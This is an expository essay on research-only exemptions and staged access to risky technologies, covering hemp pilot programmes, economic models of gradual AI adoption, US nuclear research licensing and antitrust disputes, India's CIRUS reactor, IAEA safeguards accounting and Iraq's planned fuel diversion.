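# Research-only exemptions and staged access to dangerous technologies, from nuclear reactors to advanced AI

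## What a research-only exemption is, and what it means for one to hold

A research-only exemption is a rule that permits an otherwise forbidden or licensed activity when its purpose is research. Governments have written such exemptions for nuclear reactors, chemical weapons agents, the smallpox virus and whaling, and several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now put similar terms on their own models. The usual aim is for researchers to learn what a technology can do, and how badly it can go wrong, before everyone has it. Access then widens, sometimes to general access, where any customer or member of the public can get the technology on ordinary terms.

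Hemp is a convenient small example, because little was at stake and the whole cycle took about five years. Hemp is cannabis that farmers grow for fibre and seed, and American drug law long treated it much like marijuana. In 2014 Congress made an exception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hemp as an Agricultural Commodity* (2016), certain research institutions and state departments of agriculture could grow hemp in a pilot programme if state law allowed it. The statute, as quoted in the report, required the programme to "study the growth, cultivation, or marketing of industrial hemp".

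Most of the trouble with research-only exemptions arises because permission depends on who is doing something and why, which an inspector cannot see just by looking. For example, a university's hemp and a farmer's hemp are the same plant, so an inspector cannot tell from the field whether the crop is exempt.

### Rules that resemble it

A quantity limit caps the amount, whatever the purpose. The airport rule of 100 millilitres per container of liquid applied to chemists and tourists alike. Tiered licensing sets permissions and duties by the class assigned to the user, the item or the country. The European Union, for example, sorts fireworks into categories and allows only people with specialist knowledge to buy the most powerful. In a staged release, the owner releases a technology in instalments, whatever the recipients intend to do with it, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in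 2019. A temporary moratorium stops everybody, including researchers. In 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories for a moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Joshua Gans (2024) quotes the letter in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*.

Actual rules mix these kinds. The 2014 hemp law also defined industrial hemp by how little intoxicant the plant contains, which is a quantity limit within a research exemption. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because they fail in different ways. Anyone with a measuring jug can check whether a bottle holds more than 100 millilitres, but no instrument can determine whether a field of hemp is being grown for research.

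### How access widens

Widening is any change that lets more people, purposes or quantities through, whether or not the rule's text changes. It can happen in at least four ways, but people who defend staging usually have only one in mind, which is a planned expansion based on evidence. The authority decides in advance what researchers must show, and once they show it, the next group gets access. New medicines reach the market roughly this way, going from a few volunteers to larger trials to general sale.

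An exemption can also widen by waiver, when an authority repeatedly grants an exception until it becomes normal practice and refusing it would need a special reason. This partly happened with hemp. The Congressional Research Service reports that the 2016 spending law barred federal law enforcement from interfering with state agencies, hemp growers and agricultural research, and barred the Department of Agriculture from prohibiting the transport, processing, sale or use of industrial hemp. The wording of the 2014 research exemption had not changed. Such a spending law lasts a year, and Congress can renew its terms without asking what the research has found.

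The scope of an exemption also depends on what counts as "research". The 2014 law listed marketing as a subject of study, and one way to study marketing is to sell products, which raised the question of how much selling was allowed. In 2016 the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration issued a joint statement on what the exemption covered. FDA Law Blog's *How Many Federal Agencies Does It Take to Interpret the Industrial Hemp* (2016) reports that, under the statement, universities and state agriculture departments could sell hemp products for marketing research, within or among the states that had pilot programmes. By then more than 30 states had set up programmes, which authorised either studies of the hemp industry or commercial growing. Federal agencies thus read the exemption more narrowly than some states did, and a grower could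 move from the narrow reading to the broad one without any new law.

Lastly, the effect of a fixed limit can change as technology improves. Suppose an export rule exempts computers below a stated speed. In the first year the exemption covers office machines. Fifteen years later, new office machines may be too fast to qualify, even though nobody decided to restrict them.

### Three tests of holding

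A research-only exemption has held if it meets three separate conditions. There was no leakage, meaning nobody the rule was meant to exclude got access. There was no diversion, meaning nobody with access under the exemption used it for a purpose the exemption forbids. And nobody widened the exemption without the evidence the rule required.

An exemption can pass any two of these tests and fail the third. A stolen sample is leakage even if the thief never uses it. A university that sells its pilot crop as an ordinary commodity commits diversion, even if no outsider has entered the field. A legislature that opens access because growers are impatient fails the evidence test, even if everyone inside the exemption has followed the rules for years.

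The evidence test needs care because a rule may require no evidence. Congress replaced the hemp pilots with a general production programme in the 2018 farm bill, and the Department of Agriculture issued its interim rule on 31 October 2019, according to *Industrial Hemp*, a page from NIFA, the department's research-funding arm. The 2014 exemption had required institutions to study hemp but had not specified any finding that would justify letting everyone grow it. Hemp therefore passes the evidence test only because the exemption set no evidence requirement.

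Two cautions apply to all three tests. If nobody looked for diversion, the absence of known cases is weak evidence that there was none. An exemption can also hold perfectly for decades and still not be worthwhile, if it keeps a harmless and useful thing from nearly everyone.

### Why stage access at all

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it yields 10 in each of two periods. If it is dangerous and somebody releases it, it costs 100, once. Immediate release is worth

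0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

The alternative is to keep the technology in research for the first period, where it yields only 2, and to release it in the second period if tests find no danger. Let P be the chance that a dangerous technology gets out anyway, because it leaks or because it passes the tests. Staging is then worth

2 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × P × 100 = 11 − 10P,

which beats 8 only while P is below 0.3.

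In this example, staging gives up 7 in expected benefit, because the first period brings 2 instead of the 9 expected from immediate release. In return, it prevents up to 10 in expected harm. Staging loses its advantage if three in ten dangerous technologies slip through. Suppose that a dangerous technology has a 0.2 chance of leaking and that, if it does not leak, the tests have a 0.2 chance of missing the danger. Each chance is below 0.3, but together they make P equal to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.36, so immediate release would have been better.

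The result also depends on how worried one was to begin with. At a 5% chance of danger, immediate release is worth 14, and even a flawless research stage is worth just 11.5. At 20%, immediate release is worth −4, and staging, at 10 − 20P, beats shelving the technology for good as long as P is below 0.5. (The sums assume that tests never condemn a safe technology and that a leak does the full damage. Relaxing the first assumption hurts staging, and relaxing the second helps it.)

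Delay by itself adds almost nothing here. Without tests in the first period, a release in the second has an expected benefit of 9 and an expected harm of 10, so it is better not to release at all, and the whole plan is worth 2. With perfect tests, the plan is worth 11. Economists call the difference of 9 quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

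### The economics of gradual adoption

The concept comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They studied the development of natural areas and found that a planner who ignores the prospect of learning more will be too inclined to develop now. They did not conclude that one should always wait. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of going ahead, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way" (quoted in Fisher and Hanemann, *Quasi-Option Value*, 1985).

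Fisher and Hanemann draw a distinction that is more useful for research exemptions, between independent and dependent learning. Learning is independent when information arrives without any development, as when biologists find out whether a wild plant has medical uses while leaving the land alone. It is dependent when only development produces the information, as with drilling to find out whether there is oil under the sea off California. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but it matters a great deal how much is needed to get the information. A few exploratory wells may be enough. When a little use teaches most of what there is to learn, a small research stage can be better than both a ban and a full release.

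Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, carry the argument over to technologies such as generative AI. In their model each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new one may bring a disaster, and then some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. A planner should let a sector adopt when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (discounted loss if the sector is stuck).

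Here μ is the current estimate of the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it were coming, and η is the chance that a sector cannot stop using the technology once it has adopted it. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls according to dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ), and more sectors meet the condition for adopting the technology. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up late.

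In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors that have switched would be unable to switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Twenty years without a disaster bring μ down to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. The better technology spreads more slowly because the damage is assumed to grow with the technology's capability, so faster growth means a worse disaster, while a short delay loses little of a benefit that keeps compounding. They also show that if firms bear only part of the damage, some "regulatory sandbox" improves on no regulation, with low-damage sectors adopting freely and high-damage sectors waiting until a set date.

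These figures depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's explicit assumption that society learns about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm rises with the rate of adoption. Learning by doing favours faster adoption if adoption is reversible. If it is irreversible, the answer depends on the planner's starting beliefs. An optimist who would otherwise have adopted fully should hold back somewhat, while a pessimist who would otherwise have adopted nothing may do well to adopt a little to learn whether the technology is harmful. A research-only exemption provides something close to this limited adoption. Gans adds that laboratories detect direct effects better than the effects of many people changing their behaviour at once, so even a perfectly run research stage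 could miss harms of the second kind.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together. A regulator faces a firm that may know more than it does and that gives too little weight to society's losses or too much to its own gains. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, which moves as information comes in from use or the passage of time. An earlier model, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), leads to a similar rule that a sandbox's boundary should move only when the regulator's own belief about safety changes. This rule amounts to the evidence test, since neither a firm's eagerness to expand nor the custom of granting waivers would justify moving the boundary.

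All this supports staging on the condition that the restrictions hold, which the models assume. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, exceeding the cap carries an infinite penalty, so nobody exceeds it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox, the restricted sectors wait. Neither model includes leakage or diversion, so one source of P in the worked example is zero by assumption. Whether it is close to zero in practice has to be judged from the historical record.

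### Victims of delay, and beneficiaries

Delaying a technology harms people who would have benefited from it, and some of them may die waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this argument about AI far more capable than humans in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and such AI might cure most of what kills them. He supposes that it would raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400. On that assumption, launching it immediately would increase the life expectancy of people now alive unless the chance of its killing everyone exceeded about 97%. When he accounts for safety work that lowers the risk over time, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years.

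Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist, and he leaves future generations for other work. Existing people can also reach the opposite verdict about themselves, as Haggstrom does in *Full speed ahead*, a reply he wrote at 58. He finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI could kill him before he is 65. Others want a much longer wait. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

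The worked example already counts the harm to victims of delay as the 7 that staging gives up, but the objection is that 7 may be far too low. If the benefit rises from 10 to 50 a period, immediate release is worth 80 and staging at most 47. If the harm and the value of the research stage are also multiplied by five, the limit on P returns to 0.3. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the harm grows with the benefit, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, or has a ceiling, as in Bostrom's calculation, where the worst outcome is the loss of lives that would have ended within decades anyway. Bostrom still favours a form of staging for many settings of his model, which is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.

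The other complaint is that staging protects incumbents. Exemption holders learn the technology while their rivals are barred from it, and if they also produce the evidence on which the next step depends, they have some control over when those rivals get in. This seems right, though it is more an objection to who gets an exemption than to exemptions themselves. A rule that admits any applicant who meets published conditions gives incumbents less to protect than one that names its beneficiaries. According to Axios, the AI Futures Project's proposal would spread power across more companies and countries while slowing research. Restrictions can also benefit producers who hold no exemption. While American universities ran their hemp plots, the country had no large-scale commercial production and its buyers relied on imports, so foreign growers had the most to gain from the restriction.

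## Nuclear reactors, 1946–1992: research licences at home and research reactors abroad

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country (plutonium and enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs) and of nearly every plant that could produce it. A private laboratory could own such a plant only if it was useful for research and, in the Commission's opinion, too slow to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission could also distribute this material for research or medical treatment, but it had to keep each applicant's share too small for a weapon and take the material back from anyone who used it in a way the application had not disclosed.

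This research exemption depended on the applicant's purpose but also limited the quantity of material. An applicant who lied about their purpose would still have had too little for a bomb, unless several such applicants pooled their shares. Most of the later problems with research reactors arose after governments had raised or dropped the quantity limit while still relying on promises about purpose.

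Attorney General Herbert Brownell told New York lawyers that Congress wrote the 1946 act when "fear of the atom's destructive force wholly overshadowed its promise of commercial use" (Department of Justice, 1957). American diplomats wanted much the same arrangement for the whole world. Bechhoefer (1970), in *Antitrust Powers of the AEC*, describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which a United Nations authority would have owned every reactor in its member nations except small research reactors. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, warned that the line between dangerous and harmless activities was not hard and fast, and that somebody would have to keep re-examining it. The plan failed, and the United States did not accept even the possibility that international inspection could replace international ownership until 1952.

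The 1946 act also required the Commission to find that any civilian use of atomic energy had "practical value" before licensing it, a phrase that caused trouble for a quarter of a century. According to Bechhoefer, the drafters worried that someone might invent a pill that could heat a house for a year when dropped in a pail of water, and that one company would own it. The finding would give Congress time to legislate before the pill went on sale. The phrase had little to do with electricity, since the act did not allow anyone to license a power reactor.

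### What "practical value" decided

President Eisenhower told the United Nations in December 1953 that the United States would declassify much of what it knew about fission and bring private industry into its peaceful uses. The following August, a new Atomic Energy Act, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954), allowed private ownership of reactors under two kinds of licence.

The Commission could issue a commercial licence under section 103 only after making a written finding, under section 102, that the type of reactor was "sufficiently developed to be of practical value for industrial or commercial purposes". Section 104(b) required no such finding. It covered reactors "involved in the conduct of research and development activities" that would lead to a demonstration of practical value, and the Commission was to impose the minimum of regulation on them.

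The minimum still included protecting public safety and national defence, which the Commission had to do under either section. It also had to make the terms of a research licence compatible with those of a later commercial one. The research route was easier in two other ways. A commercial applicant had to show that its reactor would serve a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material it consumed, because Congress expected fuel to be scarce. Section 105(c), which did not mention research licences, also required the Commission to send each proposed commercial licence to the Attorney General. The Attorney General then had up to 90 days to advise whether the licence would create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws.

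Congress therefore intended an unusual kind of staging. The finding of practical value depended on whether reactors worked and were economical, whereas in the models described in the previous section, a regulator holds a technology back until it learns whether the technology is dangerous. A safe reactor could still fail to qualify for a commercial licence because coal was cheaper.

Sterling Cole, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy in 1954, told a hearing that a research licence would never "ripen into" a commercial one. Once the Commission was satisfied with a type of reactor, he said, anyone who wanted to use it commercially would have to come back and apply like everybody else.

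### Power stations on research licences

Companies soon began applying to build large reactors under section 104(b). The Power Reactor Development Company received a provisional construction permit for one on 4 August 1956, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, Afl-Cio v. United States* (1960). Calling that project research was reasonable, since nobody had much experience of running any kind of power reactor.

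The label became harder to defend as the plants grew. The D.C. Circuit described this growth in *Cities of Statesville v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969). In 1962 the Commission invited utilities to build plants of 400 to 500 megawatts of electrical output with government help, and two accepted. In December 1963 Jersey Central Power & Light announced that it would build a 515-megawatt plant without government help. Bechhoefer adds that General Electric contracted to supply the reactor and that its power was to be priced competitively with power from conventional fuels.

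That announcement looked like evidence of practical value, and in 1964 the Commission opened a proceeding to decide whether to make the finding. The coal industry had asked for the proceeding. It had an interest in the outcome because the finding was also meant to end government assistance to reactors that no longer needed it.

In January 1966 the Commission declined to make a finding of practical value. It held that practical value meant a nuclear plant could compete on cost with conventional plants, and the nuclear plants then running, with outputs up to about 200 megawatts, could not. The intermediate plants of 400 to 500 megawatts might be able to, but none was finished. The Commission would not infer from small plants that plants at least three times as large could compete. Its staff conceded that the willingness of utilities to take the risk was "an impressive indication" but thought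 the statute required more than strong belief.

This was a strict standard of evidence, and in principle it had much in its favour, but the Commission used it only to decide how plants were labelled. While it waited for data from the intermediate plants, it kept issuing research licences for plants twice their size. The 1954 act did not limit the output of a research reactor, or how many copies of the same design could each count as research.

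The chairman of the Commission, Glenn Seaborg, said in February 1968 that more than half of the new steam-generating capacity announced in the United States in 1966 and 1967 was nuclear. The Commission's own count for 30 September 1969, which one of the judges attached to his opinion, shows how far things had gone:

| Status of nuclear power plants | Number | Capacity (gigawatts) | Average size (megawatts) |
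|---|---|---|---|
| Operable | 15 | 3.9 | 257 |
| Under construction | 48 | 37.7 | 785 |
| Planned, reactor ordered | 32 | 28.4 | 887 |
| Planned, reactor not ordered | 9 | 8.5 | 939 |

The first two rows come to 63 plants and 41.5 gigawatts, about 13% of the country's conventional capacity at the time. Every nuclear project that the Commission had licensed up to then had avoided the antitrust review for commercial plants. (The 63 is a slight overcount of research licences, because the Commission itself owned a few of the operable plants, such as Shippingport in Pennsylvania.)

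Under Fisher and Hanemann's distinction between independent and dependent learning, information about the cost of large reactors was dependent, since somebody had to build and run some to get it. A research exemption for a few of them made sense. But two or three intermediate plants would have supplied most of the information the Commission said it needed, and the other several dozen were ordinary power stations. The Commission's lawyers conceded in court that it did not need operating experience from plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts before making the finding.

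### The towns' lawsuit

Small municipal utilities objected. Eleven towns in North Carolina bought electricity from Duke Power, which in November 1966 applied to build three reactors in Oconee County, South Carolina. A group of municipal utilities in Massachusetts had a similar complaint about Vermont Yankee, a joint venture of ten New England power companies. The towns feared that, after years of public spending on reactor research, large private companies would control the cheap nuclear power and leave them to buy it on bad terms. The court case concerned six reactors with a combined output of 5,161 megawatts.

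They argued that Duke, which was spending about $341 million to raise its generating capacity by roughly 40%, was undertaking a commercial project by any ordinary standard. They said the reactors therefore needed commercial licences and the Attorney General had to review them. The Commission replied that it could issue only research licences because it had made no finding of practical value, and that it had no power to consider antitrust questions when issuing them.

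All nine judges let the construction permits stand, although Chief Judge Bazelon dissented in part. Judge Tamm wrote for the majority that a court reviewing an expert agency asks only whether the agency acted reasonably and had facts to support it. The Commission had read "development" to include building a plant to find out whether it could compete, and he found that Cole's statements in 1954 fitted that reading. He also found the evidence on costs unsettled. Several New York utilities were putting $170 million into an oil-fired plant on the Hudson, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that rising costs were driving companies back to coal, oil and gas. He concluded that the Commission could examine the economics of nuclear power, since the utilities were doing so themselves.

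The 1946 act had ordered the Commission to refuse any licence that might foster monopoly, but Congress replaced that order in 1954 with a milder procedure for commercial licences only. The majority concluded from this change that the Commission could not apply antitrust principles to research licences in advance.

The court did side with the towns on one point, ruling that a research construction permit could not turn into a research operating licence without a new decision on which section applied. The Commission's regulations had allowed this, and the resulting licence would have been good for 40 years of commercial sales. Now, if the Commission found practical value while the plants were under construction, it would have to issue the operating licences under section 103, with the antitrust review attached. That made the delay tolerable. It had also emerged during the argument that the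 towns wanted fair terms for buying the power and did not want construction to stop.

Judge Leventhal, writing for himself and two colleagues, agreed with the result but distrusted much of the reasoning. He argued that engineers should judge whether a reactor will work, but that courts should decide for themselves how much proof the word "practical" demands, because that is a question of law. He also thought the newspaper reports were irrelevant, because nuclear power could have practical value without beating coal everywhere, as long as it had some commercially significant place.

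Bazelon went further. The Commission had classed the projects as experiments even though it said that the basic technology was proven and that the projects ran no more than reasonable business risks. He wrote that Congress had given no sign that it meant research projects to supply electricity to "much of the country" without the antitrust review. He found it bizarre that the Commission would grant a construction permit on reasonable assurance that a reactor would be safe, but would not accept reasonable assurance that it would be profitable. He suspected that the Commission had reasons to put off its regulatory duties because it also promoted nuclear power.

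Bazelon's argument seems stronger. The majority's reading of the statute is possible, but it lets the agency decide how long the research stage lasts by choosing how much proof to require, and the agency's only practical reason to require more was to avoid a duty. By 1966 fuel was no longer scarce and large reactors no longer received subsidies, so, as Bechhoefer also points out, the antitrust procedure was the only real difference left between the two kinds of licence. The Commission had told Congress much the same thing and asked for a change in the law.

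### Congress drops the finding

On 19 December 1970, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-560* (1970) abolished the finding of practical value, which the Commission had never made for any type of power reactor. New plants for commercial purposes now needed commercial licences, regardless of their economics. The Attorney General had 180 days to advise on whether a plant would create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws, and the Commission had to make its own finding on the same question. It could still license such a plant if, for example, the area needed the power.

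Plants that already had research permits kept them, and any later licence for such a plant would also come under section 104(b). But Congress turned the research licence into a commercial one by rewriting that section to authorise licences for "industrial and commercial purposes", with no mention of research. As a concession to the towns, anyone who had tried to raise antitrust questions at the construction stage could demand a review when the plant applied for its operating licence, if they asked within 25 days of the official notice.

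Where nobody asked for an antitrust review, none took place. In a later suit by the city of Fort Pierce, Florida, the D.C. Circuit noted that three large reactors, Turkey Point 3 and 4 and St. Lucie 1, received operating licences under section 104(b) in 1972, 1973 and 1976 without an antitrust inquiry. According to a law reporter's summary, ELR's *American Pub. Power Ass'n v. NRC*, plants first licensed under section 104 may renew under it when their original 40-year licences expire, again without antitrust review.

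How much the towns lost is uncertain. Few disputes under the stronger review were decided on appeal. *ALAB-646* (1981), a decision by the appeal board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor licensing, was only the third antitrust case under section 105(c) to reach the board on its merits. That count leaves out any disputes that the companies settled by offering better terms, which would also be evidence that the review worked.

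The American research licence had no known problem with theft or outsiders, but it failed the test of evidence. Commercial use began without the finding that the law required, and Congress then repealed the requirement. The licence's scope widened mostly through broad use of the word "research", as happened later with "marketing" for hemp. Because the same safety rules applied to research and commercial licences, this did not reduce the public's protection from accidents, but it did remove a check on who would own the industry.

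### Research reactors for export

Research reactors posed a different risk abroad, where they could supply a foreign weapons programme. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace policy offered other countries reactors, fuel and training for civilian purposes. The 1954 act provided the legal basis. Section 123 required a partner country to guarantee that it would not use the material for atomic weapons, for research on them or for any other military purpose, and that it would maintain the security standards set out in its agreement.

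The first American agreements also limited quantity. They typically allowed a partner to lease up to 6 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction and makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, in uranium enriched to no more than 20%. Uranium below 20% is of no practical use in a bomb without further enrichment. But reactor designers wanted more neutrons from smaller cores, which highly enriched fuel provided. By the 1960s the United States was exporting research fuel enriched to about 90% or more, and the Soviet Union was exporting highly enriched fuel at somewhat lower levels. A recipient of either country's fuel could in principle extract the uranium chemically and use it in a weapon without enriching it further.

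### CIRUS

India got its plutonium by another route, which did not need enriched uranium. In April 1956 Canada agreed to help build a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, that would produce 40 megawatts of heat. The United States sold India the heavy water, which slows the neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. The reactor was named CIRUS, for Canada, India, Reactor and United States, and first ran in 1960.

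India promised Canada that it would use the CIRUS reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. Neither agreement provided for inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now performs such inspections, did not exist until 1957, and the parties did not bring CIRUS under its supervision afterwards. India also learned to make its own fuel rods, so the suppliers could not track used rods by controlling the supply of new ones.

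A reactor like this makes plutonium whether or not its owner wants any. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction but turns into plutonium after absorbing a neutron. To produce one megawatt of heat for one day, a reactor splits about a gram of nuclear material, and in natural uranium fuel nearly as much plutonium remains at the end, about 0.9 g. If CIRUS ran 70% of the time, its yearly output would have been

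40 MW × 365 days × 0.7 = 10,220 megawatt-days,

10,220 × 0.9 g ≈ 9.2 kg of plutonium.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses during manufacture. On these assumptions, CIRUS produced that much in a little over ten calendar months. If it ran half the time, it would have needed about fifteen. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg, so the IAEA's figure does not leave a generous margin.

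India still had to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, which it did in a plant at Trombay that opened in the mid-1960s. On 18 May 1974 it used plutonium from CIRUS in a nuclear device that it set off underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert.

The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken its promise. This claim had some basis, because the United States had spent years investigating nuclear explosions for digging canals and releasing natural gas, and the 1956 agreement with Canada did not define "peaceful". Canada and the United States had each told India before the test that they would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach, which shows that they knew the term was open to interpretation. India had not accepted their interpretation, and they could not enforce it. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it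 in 1976.

CIRUS plainly counts as diversion under Canada's definition but not under India's. By India's definition, the exemption held throughout, and an inspector with full access to the reactor would have found nothing forbidden until the explosion, and perhaps not then. Inspections would have helped by showing Canada years earlier how much plutonium India was accumulating, but they could not have settled the disagreement over definitions. Later agreements avoid this problem by banning all nuclear explosive devices, whatever their purpose.

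### How the IAEA counts

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. India never joined. In 1972 the IAEA published the terms of the standard safeguards agreement as INFCIRC/153, which still governs most inspections of research reactors. Inspections under it are meant to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of being caught. The agreement does not allow inspectors to seize the material or physically stop its removal.

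The main technique is bookkeeping. An operator divides its site into areas, records what enters and leaves each of them, and periodically counts what is there. For each area, the inspectors want to know

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Fuel at a research reactor comes in numbered elements, so the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero. Seals and cameras help inspectors confirm that nobody has swapped an element for a dummy between visits. At a plant that handles liquids or powders, the amount unaccounted for is rarely exactly zero. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Counting works best for small stocks of solid objects, which are what most research reactors hold.

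The IAEA sets its targets for speed by estimating how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused plutonium, or uranium enriched to 20% or more | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | About a week to three weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | One to three months | Three months |
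| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

In the first row, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that has completed all its preparations and takes fresh highly enriched fuel the day after an inspection could finish the metal parts before the inspectors are due back. The IAEA accepts this because more frequent visits would be expensive and unpopular, and because the state would still have other work to do before it had a usable weapon.

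INFCIRC/153 also exempts small quantities, like the American act of 1946. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, which is an eighth of a significant quantity if all of it is plutonium. Highly enriched uranium counts towards the limit by weight times enrichment, so a state could exempt about 1.1 kg of uranium at 93%. Uranium enriched to less than 20% is given a lower weighting, so a state could exempt up to 80 kg at 5%. These limits apply to the whole country, so a government cannot increase the exemption by spreading material over many laboratories, as applicants under the 1946 act might have done.

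A state may also exempt up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, about as much as a reactor the size of CIRUS holds. That amount is harmless only if there is no reactor to put it in, and a state with a reactor must declare it. Smaller sites also get lighter treatment without any exemption. INFCIRC/153 allows one routine inspection a year at sites where the stock and the yearly throughput stay under 5 "effective kilograms", a unit that counts highly enriched uranium by its weight times the square of its enrichment.

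### Iraq's reactor fuel

Iraq tested the system in the way its designers had feared. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had two research reactors at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, one Soviet and one French. Their fuel, enriched to 80% and 93%, was all under IAEA safeguards.

In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait. Its own secret effort to enrich uranium was years from success, so its leaders ordered a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel, both fresh and used, and make a single weapon from it by about April 1991. Engineers began to equip a laboratory for the chemical separation. IAEA inspectors, who visited Tuwaitha roughly twice a year, checked the fuel in November 1990 and correctly reported that every element was in place. Iraq intended to start removing fuel after that inspection, in the interval before the next one.

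The air war that began in January 1991 ended the plan before Iraq had extracted any of the uranium. Inspectors accounted for the fuel after the war and had it shipped out of the country by early 1994. They learned of the crash programme only in August 1995, after the official who had run it, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan.

It is tempting to call this a success, because no safeguarded material went missing. In the terms of this history, no diversion took place. But bombing prevented it, and the inspectors did not know that it was coming. Had the war started six months later, the IAEA might well have discovered the loss at its next visit, which would have met its purpose of detection and left Iraq with the uranium. (Whether Iraq could have built a working bomb on that timetable is doubtful. Its engineers still had serious problems with the design, and the chemistry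 would probably have taken longer than their leaders wished.)

Iraq had also hidden entire enrichment plants from the IAEA, which at the time concentrated on material states had declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access to information and places, which helps them find secret sites. The protocol does not address the quicker route Iraq had planned, in which a state openly, or almost openly, breaks the rules with material it lawfully holds.

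### Most research reactors were never misused

Defenders of Atoms for Peace can reasonably reply that its results would count as a major success in most fields of regulation. Countries have built more than 800 research reactors since the 1940s and used them to train generations of physicists and engineers and to produce medical isotopes for millions of patients. On the public record, perhaps a dozen countries have used one for weapons work or for undeclared experiments that might have led to it, and several of those experiments yielded no more than a few grams of plutonium.

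The reply is right about the typical research reactor. Most run at under 10 megawatts, and many at a fraction of one megawatt. By the CIRUS calculation, a natural-uranium reactor needs about 35 megawatts to make a significant quantity of plutonium in a year, so a 1-megawatt reactor would take about 35 years. The legal terms set no limit on quantity, but a reactor that small makes plutonium so slowly that the peaceful-use promise hardly matters.

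The record is worse for large research reactors. Canada supplied Taiwan with a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor much like CIRUS, but under IAEA safeguards. The United States twice pressed Taiwan to stop work that pointed towards a weapon, the second time in 1988, when the reactor shut down for good. France helped Israel to build a heavy-water reactor at Dimona, which Israel described as a research reactor for peaceful purposes and which outside analysts regard as the source of the plutonium in its arsenal. Including CIRUS, three large exported heavy-water research reactors had ties to weapons programmes. The sample is small, and governments that wanted weapons were presumably keener than others to buy such reactors, which is a reason for caution in blaming the reactors themselves. But it also means that good behaviour by recipients in general is little guide to the applicants a supplier should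 worry about.

A sensible response would restrict the few dangerous cases and leave the rest alone, and after 1974 suppliers moved partly in that direction. The main exporting countries began meeting to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. In 1978 Congress required countries importing American reactors or fuel to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Both measures focused on the buyer, while the other approach was to change the fuel.

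### Weaker fuel

In 1978 the US Department of Energy started a programme to convert research reactors from highly enriched uranium to fuel enriched to just under 20%. The difficulty was fitting enough uranium into the core. A core that holds 5 kg of uranium-235 needs 5.4 kg of uranium at 93% enrichment but 25.3 kg at 19.75%, and the fuel plates cannot grow much without impairing the reactor's performance. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory and elsewhere therefore developed compounds that pack more uranium into the same volume, the most successful of which was a uranium silicide. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the American research reactors it licensed to convert as soon as suitable fuel and federal money were available, and in 1988 it approved the silicide fuel for research reactors.

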